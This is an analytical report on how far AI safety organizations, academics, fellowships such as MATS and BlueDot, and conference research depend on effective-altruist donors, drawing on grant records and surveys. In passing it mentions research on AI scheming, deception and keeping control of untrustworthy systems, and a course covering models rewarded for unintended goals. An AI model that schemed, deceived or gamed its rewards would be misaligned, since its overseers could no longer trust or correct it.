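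Cari Tuna, who founded Good Ventures with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, compares AI to nuclear power. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she argued that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear energy nearly out of existence, and that better rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She wants AI companies and countries to coordinate, but her comparison assumes that the industry should survive. The couple's grants for testing models and improving company practices make sense under the same assumption.

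The disagreement is fairly new. When Open Philanthropy was funding MIRI, MIRI was still trying to make superintelligence safe to build, much like EA's other technical grantees. Habryka now lists the LessWrong community's preference for solving alignment over avoiding superintelligence among its worst judgments. MIRI's change of strategy was also a financial risk, because it didn't know whether past donors would fund a public campaign. Many did, and returning donors supplied 62 percent of individual donations in December 2025.

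MIRI has called for a halt that could shut down Anthropic, a company in which its donor Moskovitz had invested. An organization controlled by its funders would be unlikely to campaign for such a policy, so MIRI's position is good evidence that it forms its own views. The position is little evidence of financial independence, since Moskovitz gave MIRI the $10 million after it had published its call for a halt. A donor who is unsure which approach will work may fund both MIRI and Anthropic.

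Lightcone faces a similar choice over Anthropic's staff. Habryka expects them to donate enormous sums and would like to build systems to help them give. But he admits that Lightcone's hostility to AI companies makes it a poor fit for distributing that money.

### How far the two communities overlap

Two surveys by Open Philanthropy give some idea of how often people reached the field through each community. Open Philanthropy invited people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI, and got about 200 responses in 2020 and 350 in 2023. It asked which organizations, people and programs had been important in getting them involved or making them more productive. The 2023 survey presented many items one by one, then asked respondents for their top four.

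| Item among respondents' top four, 2023 | Times chosen, to the nearest 5 |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| EA conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 |
| Lightcone, apart from LessWrong | 15 |

About 36 percent of respondents chose 80,000 Hours. Between 13 and 24 percent chose Yudkowsky's writing, other writing on LessWrong, or both. This figure is a range because the published counts do not show how many people chose both. EA's organizations were a more common influence in this group than rationalist writing, although rationalist writing was important to a substantial minority.

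The invitation list probably favored EA, because an EA funder chose whom to invite. The sample also included people who worked on risks other than AI. Rose, whose team ran the surveys, warned that they were poor at detecting harm, since people LessWrong had driven away from the field would not have been invited. The surveys also asked about influence, not membership. Someone who chose both LessWrong and 80,000 Hours might belong to both communities or neither, so these figures don't measure what percentage of rationalists are also effective altruists.

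Conflicts of interest also show how closely people in the field are connected. Habryka says about half of the people who recommend grants for Tallinn's fund have usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff. This suggests that the fund, though independent of Coefficient Giving, still draws its advisers from a small social circle. The recusals also cost Lightcone money, since fewer people can argue for it.

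Habryka helps run the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA funder. Members of that fund started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund in 2024, and it became a Lightcone program in 2025. If every effective altruist left the field, Lightcone might keep most of its current donors but lose colleagues, tenants and some grantmakers.

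## Senior academics who entered the field and who pays for their work

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were eminent computer scientists before they became known for warning about AI, and none of them needs an EA donor to earn a living. But Open Philanthropy provided most of the known funding for Russell's research center at Berkeley, and it was one of five named donors to the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025. A much larger group of researchers now publishes on AI safety at the main machine learning conferences. Most of them probably have no EA grant, although nobody seems to have counted. Very few work on the catastrophic risks that EA donors care about most.

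### Seven academics and their employers

The table includes Russell, Bengio, Hinton and David Krueger, a younger professor who also runs a campaign group. A list of famous names proves little, because anyone can choose names that suit the argument. The table therefore also includes every other computer scientist at an American university among the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by Bengio. This rule adds three people. It favors academics whom governments trust, so it may understate ties to EA.

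| Academic | Employer | Known funders of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Mostly Open Philanthropy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Open Philanthropy, the Canadian research organization CIFAR, LawZero's other donors |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus) | Not established |
| David Krueger | Université de Montréal | Canadian research chairs, small gifts to Evitable |
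| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon University | Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University (emeritus) | Future of Life Institute |
| Arvind Narayanan | Princeton University | Not established |

The broad count includes at least four of the seven. Conitzer, Dietterich and Russell received grants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Grants of that kind, made more than a decade ago, are almost no evidence of who could stop their work today.

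### What brought them to the subject

Russell was asking about the consequences of advanced AI long before EA existed. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" He was already persuaded of the risks when Open Philanthropy decided to fund him in 2016. It judged him more focused on them than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of.

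Bengio received EA money more than five years before he became seriously alarmed about AI, if his own account is right. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) records a grant of $2.4 million over four years to his institute, now called Mila, for research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and his co-investigators got $1.6 million of it. He says ChatGPT convinced him in early 2023 that machines might match human intelligence far sooner than he had expected, and he began to fear for his children and grandchild. The grant may still have made the subject familiar in Montreal.

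He told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He too said progress had been faster than he expected. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) quotes him telling Rolling Stone that the replacement of humans by smarter machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Effective altruists rank the two problems the same way, but Hinton's stated reason was what he had seen language models do.

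The others vary more. Krueger trained in deep learning under Bengio and was working on safety by 2018, when he interned on Google DeepMind's safety team. Dietterich came to the subject through robustness, which means keeping systems reliable in conditions their designers did not foresee, and has been skeptical of warnings about superintelligence. Narayanan co-wrote an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Dietterich and Narayanan are not evidence that senior academics share EA's fears, although seeing them listed as advisers to a safety report could give that impression.

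The evidence here is mostly these academics' own accounts of why they changed their minds, and people don't always know what influenced them. The dates are firmer evidence. Russell's interest predates EA, and Bengio and Hinton spoke out when the technology improved, not when donors offered them money.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) studies how to build machines that learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal. It began in 2016 with co-investigators at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Open Philanthropy would be CHAI's primary funder.

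According to Open Philanthropy, Russell already had some money for his own research and his students: about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British foundation), $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency). He had already committed most of it, or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a new center without substantial extra funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide that soon.

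Russell had also applied to a possible public funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), for $7–10 million over ten years, or $0.7–1 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.1 million a year and chose not to wait for the NSF's decision. The NSF is not on CHAI's list of sponsors, so Russell probably didn't get the grant. The list names Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research institute, but gives no amounts.

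Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff to help academic researchers. Anyone who searched only for grants to the university would miss that money.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launching CHAI, over five years |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff |
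| Probably January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Engineers and other support |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 | Interns |
| **Total** | | **$20.1M** | |

The smaller amounts come from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, and a later Open Philanthropy grant page for the engineers. Others come from Longterm Wiki's copies of grant records, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. BERI received 12 percent of the total, but its true share is higher because that figure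 excludes a February 2022 grant whose amount is not established.

Other EA funders gave far less than Open Philanthropy. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts funding up to June 2022 at over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. The three grants to the university in the table total $17.7 million. The $0.6 million difference is probably due to Open Philanthropy's April 2024 change to the renewal amount, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* notes.

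Adding these gifts to the money Russell had in 2016 gives $20.7 million paid directly to CHAI or to him, not counting BERI. Of this, 86 percent is EA-linked by the narrow count and 91 percent by the broad count, which also includes Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute. The total excludes professors' salaries, any money from CITRIS and any research grants the other professors brought with them, so EA's share of CHAI's full cost is lower. The narrow share would fall below half only if the excluded money came to more than $14.9 million.

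CHAI would therefore probably fail the removal test. Berkeley would still employ Russell, but the grants paid for students, postdocs, engineers and interns. Even with the grants, CHAI was smaller than he had hoped. In 2016 he thought a fully funded center could eventually spend about $7 million a year, but the 2021 renewal provides $2.4 million.

The five-year renewal ended around January 2026. It is not established whether Coefficient Giving has replaced it. If not, CHAI is already going through the test. Coefficient Giving was still funding people close to CHAI in February 2025, when it gave $775,000 to the Berkeley laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original co-investigators, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. It had earlier given $330,000 each to two other Berkeley professors, Dawn Song and David Wagner, for research on making AI systems harder to fool (Open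 Philanthropy).

Open Philanthropy hoped for this kind of influence, arguing in 2016 that a well-funded center at a major university would make safety an accepted part of machine learning and that more researchers would choose to work on it. If that happened, some academics with no EA grant entered the field partly because EA had made it respectable, which would tie their entry to EA but not their current work.

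### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that answers questions truthfully but has no goals and takes no actions of its own. LawZero hopes such a system could supervise the AI agents that companies are building. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported that LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. That is more than CHAI's known total funding over ten years.

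LawZero named five donors at its launch: Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It did not publish what share each gave. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages accounts for many rich donors, so naming it does little to identify who gave the money.

The Gates Foundation began funding LawZero two months later. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero would not disclose the size of the grant but said its total funding had risen from $30 million to more than $35 million. If the whole increase came from Gates, the foundation supplied about a seventh of LawZero's funding.

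Nobody outside LawZero can therefore say whether it is EA-linked by the narrow count. It is only if Coefficient Giving gave more than $17.5 million of the $35 million. If the five launch donors had each given $6 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 17 percent, although Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute would together have supplied 51 percent. Equal gifts are unlikely, and Coefficient Giving's actual share could easily be above or below half.

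In February 2026 The Globe and Mail reported that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, with more than $100 million reportedly under discussion. If those are Canadian dollars, that is about US$70 million. If the government paid that amount, EA donors would account for no more than a third of LawZero's total funding, even if they had given all of the first $35 million. A letter of intent is not a payment, but LawZero had about 30 employees at the time and planned to have more than 100, so it may already be making plans that depend on the money.

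Bengio would lose little if LawZero closed, since he would still have his university post. After the 2017 grant began, Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, gave his institute, Mila, another $2 million over two years for AI safety research. It is not established how much of that reached Bengio's own group.

### Evitable

Krueger has an unusually wide range of ties. He was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI safety institute and came up with the idea for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. He is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, so his post is less secure than Russell's or Bengio's.

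In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to end the race to develop more powerful AI by informing and organizing the public. In its funding appeal on Manifund, Evitable proposed turning the 2026 US midterm elections into a "referendum" on whether companies should keep developing frontier AI. Most of the money would pay for the first staff, legal work and communications.

Krueger's appeal, *Evitable*, asked for $1.5 million. With a month to go it had raised $5,182, and his Manifund account shows that he eventually withdrew $5,282. One person gave $5,000 of that. The total was about a third of 1 percent of the goal and would not pay one employee for a year.

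The failed appeal doesn't prove that EA donors rejected Evitable. Donors may have given to it elsewhere, and the sum Krueger wanted was equal to a quarter of everything Manifund directed to AI safety in 2025. Wanting to halt AI doesn't rule out EA money either, since Moskovitz supports MIRI, which also wants to halt it. But a professor's salary covers research and teaching, so Krueger still had to find donors for a political campaign.

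### Safety papers at the main conferences

The seven academics are a tiny part of academic AI safety. Most machine learning researchers publish at a few large annual conferences, and several teams have counted the safety papers there.

The most useful count of work on severe risks is Silva's, which covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. To count as safety, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Silva left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their papers.

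A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. A second model agreed with it 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep for closer study. The two agreed much less on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the growth is too steep for any plausible error to remove it.

Other definitions give very different numbers. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords and included work on hate speech and misinformation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted robustness and much of the work on explaining models' decisions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at generative AI research from leading companies and universities, wherever it was published.

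| Count | Period | Safety papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2025 | Over 2,000 | About 12% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025, without two major 2025 conferences | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

Silva compared the first and third of these directly. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva's first screening classified only 27 percent that way. A wide definition favors the claim that academia has overtaken EA, but much of the work it adds would exist even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

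Roytburg and Miller also found 9,634 authors who had written on safety and not on ethics, but only 1,233 of them, about one in eight, had written two or more papers. Many of the others were probably students who helped with a single project, so the number of academics who specialize in safety is far smaller than the number of authors.

No published study appears to have measured how many of these authors have an EA-linked grant, but a rough check suggests that most do not. Roytburg and Miller's data contain 3.2 authors per paper, so the 1,282 papers of 2025 would have had about 4,100 authors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 grants by Coefficient Giving that year. Each grant would have had to support nine authors to reach half of them, and many of the grants went to groups that train people or write policy. Earlier grants that were still running would raise the number of funded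 authors, as would large grants to laboratories that publish a lot.

A proper study would have to use the acknowledgements where authors name their funders, and even those can be interpreted in different ways. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), nine authors named their sources of support. Three listed Open Philanthropy, one of them alongside a Stanford fellowship. The rest named public research councils, private foundations, Google or OpenAI, and Bengio named only CIFAR. A researcher counting papers would classify the whole work as EA-funded, but one counting these nine authors would classify only a third of them that way.

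### What academics could do without EA money

If EA donors left, Hinton could go on warning about AI, and Russell and Bengio would keep their posts, reputations and access to governments. Tenure protects professors' opinions from donors better than anything available to nonprofit staff. The concern of people who don't need EA money is evidence against the view that concern about AI is a product of that money.

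A professor's tenure doesn't pay for the engineers a research center needs. Junior staff on short contracts do much of the research, and they are the most exposed if a donor leaves. Senior academics give the case for AI safety independent support, but CHAI has not become financially independent in ten years, and LawZero will need either Canada's money or continued donations.

The wider group of conference authors could cope with losing EA money more easily, partly because much of their research is useful to AI companies. Three such topics make up 72 percent of Silva's safety papers: interpretability, attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and alignment training. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that industry has captured much academic AI research because companies have the money, computing power and talent, and universities follow their lead. They admit that this explanation rests heavily on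 their own perceptions. If they are right, many conference authors depend on the companies whose models they study, even though they don't depend on EA.

Academics have not taken over the subjects closest to EA's concerns. Silva found only 28 papers from a six-year period that were mainly about keeping control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. They made up 1.3 percent of the safety papers. This figure greatly understates the amount of research because Silva left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where nonprofits such as Redwood, METR and Apollo publish much of their work. But it also means that the main conferences have few specialists who could replace those nonprofits if EA donors stopped funding them.

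## Training and fellowship programs

EA groups and donors helped start several programs that train people for AI safety work, including the two best documented, MATS and BlueDot Impact. Coefficient Giving has remained a large funder of both. People can now go through either program without joining EA, and many probably do, but neither program seems to have published how many of its participants are effective altruists.

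### The usual route

Newcomers often start with a short course from BlueDot or a campus group. Some then attend a technical boot camp such as ARENA or join a research program such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, and later apply for a fellowship such as MATS, ERA or Pivotal. MATS recommends SPAR and ARENA to its applicants as preparation. People who want to work on policy can apply for the Horizon fellowship.

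| Program | Founding host | First known funder | Funder today |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving; share not established |
| BlueDot Impact | EA group in Cambridge, England | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving and unnamed donors |
| AI Safety Camp | Not established | Not established | No major funder |
| Pivotal | Former director of EA Switzerland | Not established | Not established |
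| ARENA, SPAR, ERA, Horizon | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI and Anthropic programs | The companies | The companies | The companies |

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is probably the oldest of these programs. It has run on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has never received a grant from a major funder, although it may have received small ones from EA donors. It would survive if Coefficient Giving left the field, but it is tiny compared with MATS or BlueDot.

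AI companies now pay for some training themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a program that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI gives each fellow a monthly stipend, computing power and a mentor from its staff, and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset in return. It doesn't require academic credentials or give fellows access to its internal systems. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of programs open to outsiders, lists a paid residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

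These programs don't need EA money. But OpenAI's fellows can work in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that has run its own fellowship, Astra, so they may share an office with people who came through the older programs. The fellows also depend on OpenAI, whose products many of them will study.

### MATS

According to Longterm Wiki, MATS began in 2021 as SERI MATS, a program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and was independent by summer 2023. Open Philanthropy's $250,000 grant to the students behind it is dated 2019, so either the grant paid for earlier work or one of the dates is wrong.

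For its fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants and accepted 63. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the next cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS offered about 120 places that summer and put about 63 people on a waiting list (MATS (2026)). The number of places had roughly doubled since the fifth cohort, but the acceptance rate had fallen from 15 percent to about 5 percent. Not all of the applicants were new to the field, since 569 of them, about 26 percent, had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

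Mentors have always largely decided who gets in. Until 2026, each mentor's research stream reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against written criteria, which did not include belonging to EA. For experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35 percent for technical ability and 15 percent for soft skills. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted.

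MATS did, however, test whether applicants saw the risks of AI as it did, by asking them to rank several risks and giving them up to 100 points for matching its own order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these points with the mentors' choices. Among applicants in the top fifth by points, 15.1 percent were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 3.8 percent in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of earlier AI safety activity an applicant listed barely predicted whether they were ranked. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had listed more kinds only slightly more often than chance.

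So an outsider who agrees with MATS about the risks has a reasonable chance of selection, while a long-standing community member who disagrees may struggle. Effective altruists probably do well on the question because they have spent years debating which risks are worst, but anyone can learn the answer from a free course. References depend more on whom an applicant knows. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other kind, and people already in the EA community may find one more easily.

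Funders have some influence over what fellows study. In 2023–24, MATS was short of money and said that the number of fellows it could support depended partly on how enthusiastic its funders were about the mentors. A donor who likes one research approach can therefore help it grow without interviewing applicants. Coefficient Giving has also evaluated MATS's results in detail several times but has not published the evaluations.

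### What MATS's alumni report

MATS received 123 responses to a voluntary survey of its alumni in 2025 and used 106 of them to compare cohorts. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying commentary puts connections and résumés ahead of skills, although more alumni named skills than either of the other two.

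The survey's figures on employers look unreliable. Among the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94 percent reportedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a leading AI company. People on a company's safety team might be counted in both groups, but the table implies that about 81 percent of all 106 respondents worked at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe.

An earlier survey is more useful because its response rate is known. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of about 157 (46 percent) replied. Of those, 56 (78 percent) were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such research, to 90 percent, if all of them were. It is probably in the upper half of that range, since many people who stay in a field ignore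 surveys too.

Neither survey appears to have produced a figure for EA membership. The closest substitute comes from MATS, which asked its mentors in 2023–24 how strongly reducing AI risk motivated fellows. MATS reported a median score of 8 out of 10, where 5 meant a fellow who might switch to other work if safety became too inconvenient. But a fellow could score 10 without caring at all about other EA causes, such as malaria or animal welfare.

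### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot grew out of an AI safety reading group in Cambridge, where newcomers kept giving up because they couldn't follow the discussion. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind, put together a structured curriculum, and Dewi Erwan ran the course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* credits the local effective altruism group with designing and running the program, and reports that one early round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

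The AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme was formally tied to EA. Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* names the group's legal entity, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, as the organizer. It also credits people at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the original host of MATS, with a second curriculum on AI governance. So the same small group of student organizers helped two of the main training programs, AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS.

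In 2022 the team behind the course set up BlueDot Impact as a separate organization. In its founding announcement, BlueDot said the team had also run a course on alternative proteins, a subject that interests effective altruists because of their concern for farmed animals. BlueDot's *About us* now traces its history to "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and doesn't mention EA. BlueDot claims to have trained over 10,000 people. It has 20 staff and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

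| Date | Grant from Open Philanthropy | Period |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Amount not established | Not established |
| June 2023 | $388,890 | Not established |
| August 2024 | $2,468,511 | Two years |
| Probably 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years |

The amounts come from Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* and *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, and from Good Ventures' grant records. They add up to $28.5 million, or 40 percent of the $71 million that BlueDot says it has raised. BlueDot reports raising $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, so most of the remaining $41 million probably arrived in 2026. The page where BlueDot reports its fundraising doesn't name the donors. If Coefficient Giving gave more than $7 million beyond the $28.5 million, it has supplied more than half of BlueDot's money, and BlueDot is EA-linked by the narrow count.

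BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million to people who want to change careers or start projects. Some of that probably came from Coefficient Giving, so a newcomer could live on EA money for months and know only that it came from BlueDot. A study of where new researchers get their funding would also have to check who funds their funders.

### A study of 647 alumni

The largest public dataset on fellowship alumni covers 647 current and former participants in nine programs, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and fellowships at GovAI and IAPS. Its compiler found their profiles through LinkedIn and reviewed them by hand with help from AI tools. A third of the participants had been at MATS. The nine programs' totals add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people attended more than one program.

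In all, 139 people (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 afterward, so at least 13 had done both. ERA seems to be an early step for many people, as 20 percent of its alumni went on to another fellowship, about twice the share who had done one before. At MATS, by contrast, 15 percent had done one before and 7 percent did one afterward. The most common pairings, with 13 links each, were MATS with SPAR and GovAI with ERA.

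These figures weaken the idea that the same few people circulate from one EA-funded program to the next, since almost 88 percent of participants had no earlier fellowship on record. But that doesn't show they came from outside EA. Someone who spent three years in an EA student group and took BlueDot's course would still count as having no earlier fellowship. The figures may also undercount people who attend more than one program, because people leave things off LinkedIn and those still in a program had not had time to start another.

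The compiler said they had no formal definition of who "works in AI safety" and called the career results directional, not conclusive. The data also don't show what fellows would have done otherwise. In response to a reader's question, the compiler estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, had gone to the leading AI companies, not counting those on safety teams. Nobody recorded whether any of the 647 fellows belonged to EA.

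### How applicants hear about the programs

EA channels were central to MATS's recruitment in 2023. MATS relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety chat groups, LessWrong, the EA Forum, and the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals. It also expected its scholars to know roughly as much as someone who had taken the Cambridge course. After 381 people interested in that summer's program told MATS how they had heard of it, MATS concluded that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities".

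That is the best direct evidence available, but it does not separate the two communities, and many of the people who filled in the form never became fellows. MATS had also just begun advertising on Twitter and through a popular YouTube channel, and contacting AI safety student groups. The number of applicants per cohort has since grown fivefold. There seems to be no comparable published breakdown for 2026, or for BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, ERA, Pivotal, Horizon or the company programs in any year.

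MATS asked its 2026 applicants which courses and programs they had taken, but an error in the form swapped the follow-up questions. Applicants who ticked "research program" saw questions about courses, and vice versa. MATS considers the detailed answers unreliable except from people who ticked both, so it can't say with confidence how many applicants came from BlueDot.

80,000 Hours probably still sends people into the field. It was the most common influence in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, followed by university groups. But many respondents had entered the field years earlier, so their answers are poor evidence of what brings in newcomers, such as a software engineer who became worried about AI in 2026 after reading about the Hugging Face break-in.

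Students can now find AI safety without going through an EA group. MIT has a separate AI safety group, MAIA, which offers an eight-week reading course. EA money can still reach such groups. In a 2026 EA Forum update, Coefficient Giving advertised support for group organizers, along with scholarships and money for career changes. It is unclear whether MAIA has received any of this funding.

Some people come to AI safety from unrelated careers. A MATS staff member spent seven years analyzing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team before he switched careers in 2025, after taking courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. His biography doesn't mention EA, so he apparently didn't come through an EA group, though he may still have ties to EA. MATS still advertises on the EA Forum, where it says it welcomes people "that traditional pipelines may overlook" (MATS).

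### Whether the courses assume EA ideas

Most of the technical material doesn't depend on EA arguments. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) begins with how neural networks work and then covers trends in AI progress. Later weeks cover what happens when developers reward a model for something slightly different from what they want, as well as deception, safety techniques and policy. A student can follow all of this while rejecting every EA argument about charity or future generations. Ngo intended even the early Cambridge curriculum for people from a wide range of backgrounds.

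The Cambridge organizers, however, modeled the format on EA's introductory fellowship and thought one benefit of the course was that more effective altruists would understand AI risk and choose their causes better. That purpose has largely disappeared from view. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, a local version of BlueDot's current course, is for "professionals from any field, technical or not". It starts with the race between companies to build AGI, and participants consider where they could help.

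The choice of topics still reflects the view that AGI is a serious prospect. A professor who thinks bias or surveillance is the main problem would not open a course with the race to AGI. But many people outside EA now take AGI seriously too, including some of the senior academics who advise governments.

BlueDot's career advice is closer to EA. BlueDot tells newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs, and 80,000 Hours has long given similar advice. A student could adopt this approach without learning where it came from.

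### How an EA-founded program can train few effective altruists

The share of effective altruists in a cohort depends on who applies and who gets in, and a program's founders control neither completely. If *p* is the share of applicants who are effective altruists, and *k* is how many times likelier they are than others to get a place, their share of the cohort is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose MATS favors effective altruists, accepting 20 of the 200 who apply and 100 of the 2,000 other applicants. Effective altruists would be twice as likely to get in as everyone else, but they would make up only 17 percent of the cohort. They could also be a minority even if an EA donor paid every stipend.

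The whole workforce would change more slowly. If the field already had 300 graduates of such programs, half of them effective altruists, then three new cohorts like this one would lower the effective altruist share from 50 to 32 percent. Earlier graduates also tend to hold the senior posts and do much of the hiring. Newcomers from outside EA could soon outnumber effective altruists among junior researchers while most of their managers still came from the movement.

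All these inputs are invented, because no program has published the real ones. To replace them, a program would have to ask all its applicants whether they consider themselves effective altruists, whether they have been active in an EA group, and how they first heard of AI safety. It would have to report the answers separately for applicants, fellows and people still working in the field two years later. Asking again at the end of the program would show who had joined or left EA in the meantime. Applicants might hide an affiliation they thought would count against them, so whoever chooses the fellows shouldn't see the answers.

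Comparing fellows' careers with those of rejected applicants would help too. If most rejected applicants found AI safety jobs anyway, the EA-funded programs would matter less to the supply of workers than their size suggests. A recent audit of 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, ERA and Horizon, found that none had published such a comparison and only two had published a response rate for their surveys. One objection is that the comparison would not capture a program's effect on its best fellows, who may account for most of its value and have no equals among the people it turned down. But the comparison would take little work, since the programs already have the applicants' scores and could look up most of their careers online.

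## What surveys say about how AI safety workers identify

No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety workers whether they consider themselves effective altruists. The best available estimate is that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025, and the closest surveys had between 19 and 329 respondents. EA organizations or funders picked most of the respondents, and the rest volunteered on EA and rationalist websites. Their answers are some evidence of how close people in the field want to be to EA, but they don't show what share of workers now belong to it.

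### How many people there are to ask

Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the early funding figures, estimated the size of the AI safety workforce in September 2025. He used an AI research tool to help find AI safety organizations, then estimated from their websites how many full-time jobs each devoted to the subject. His totals were 620 people in technical research and 489 in policy, advocacy and other work, which he rounded to 600 and 500. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so the non-technical side had grown much faster.

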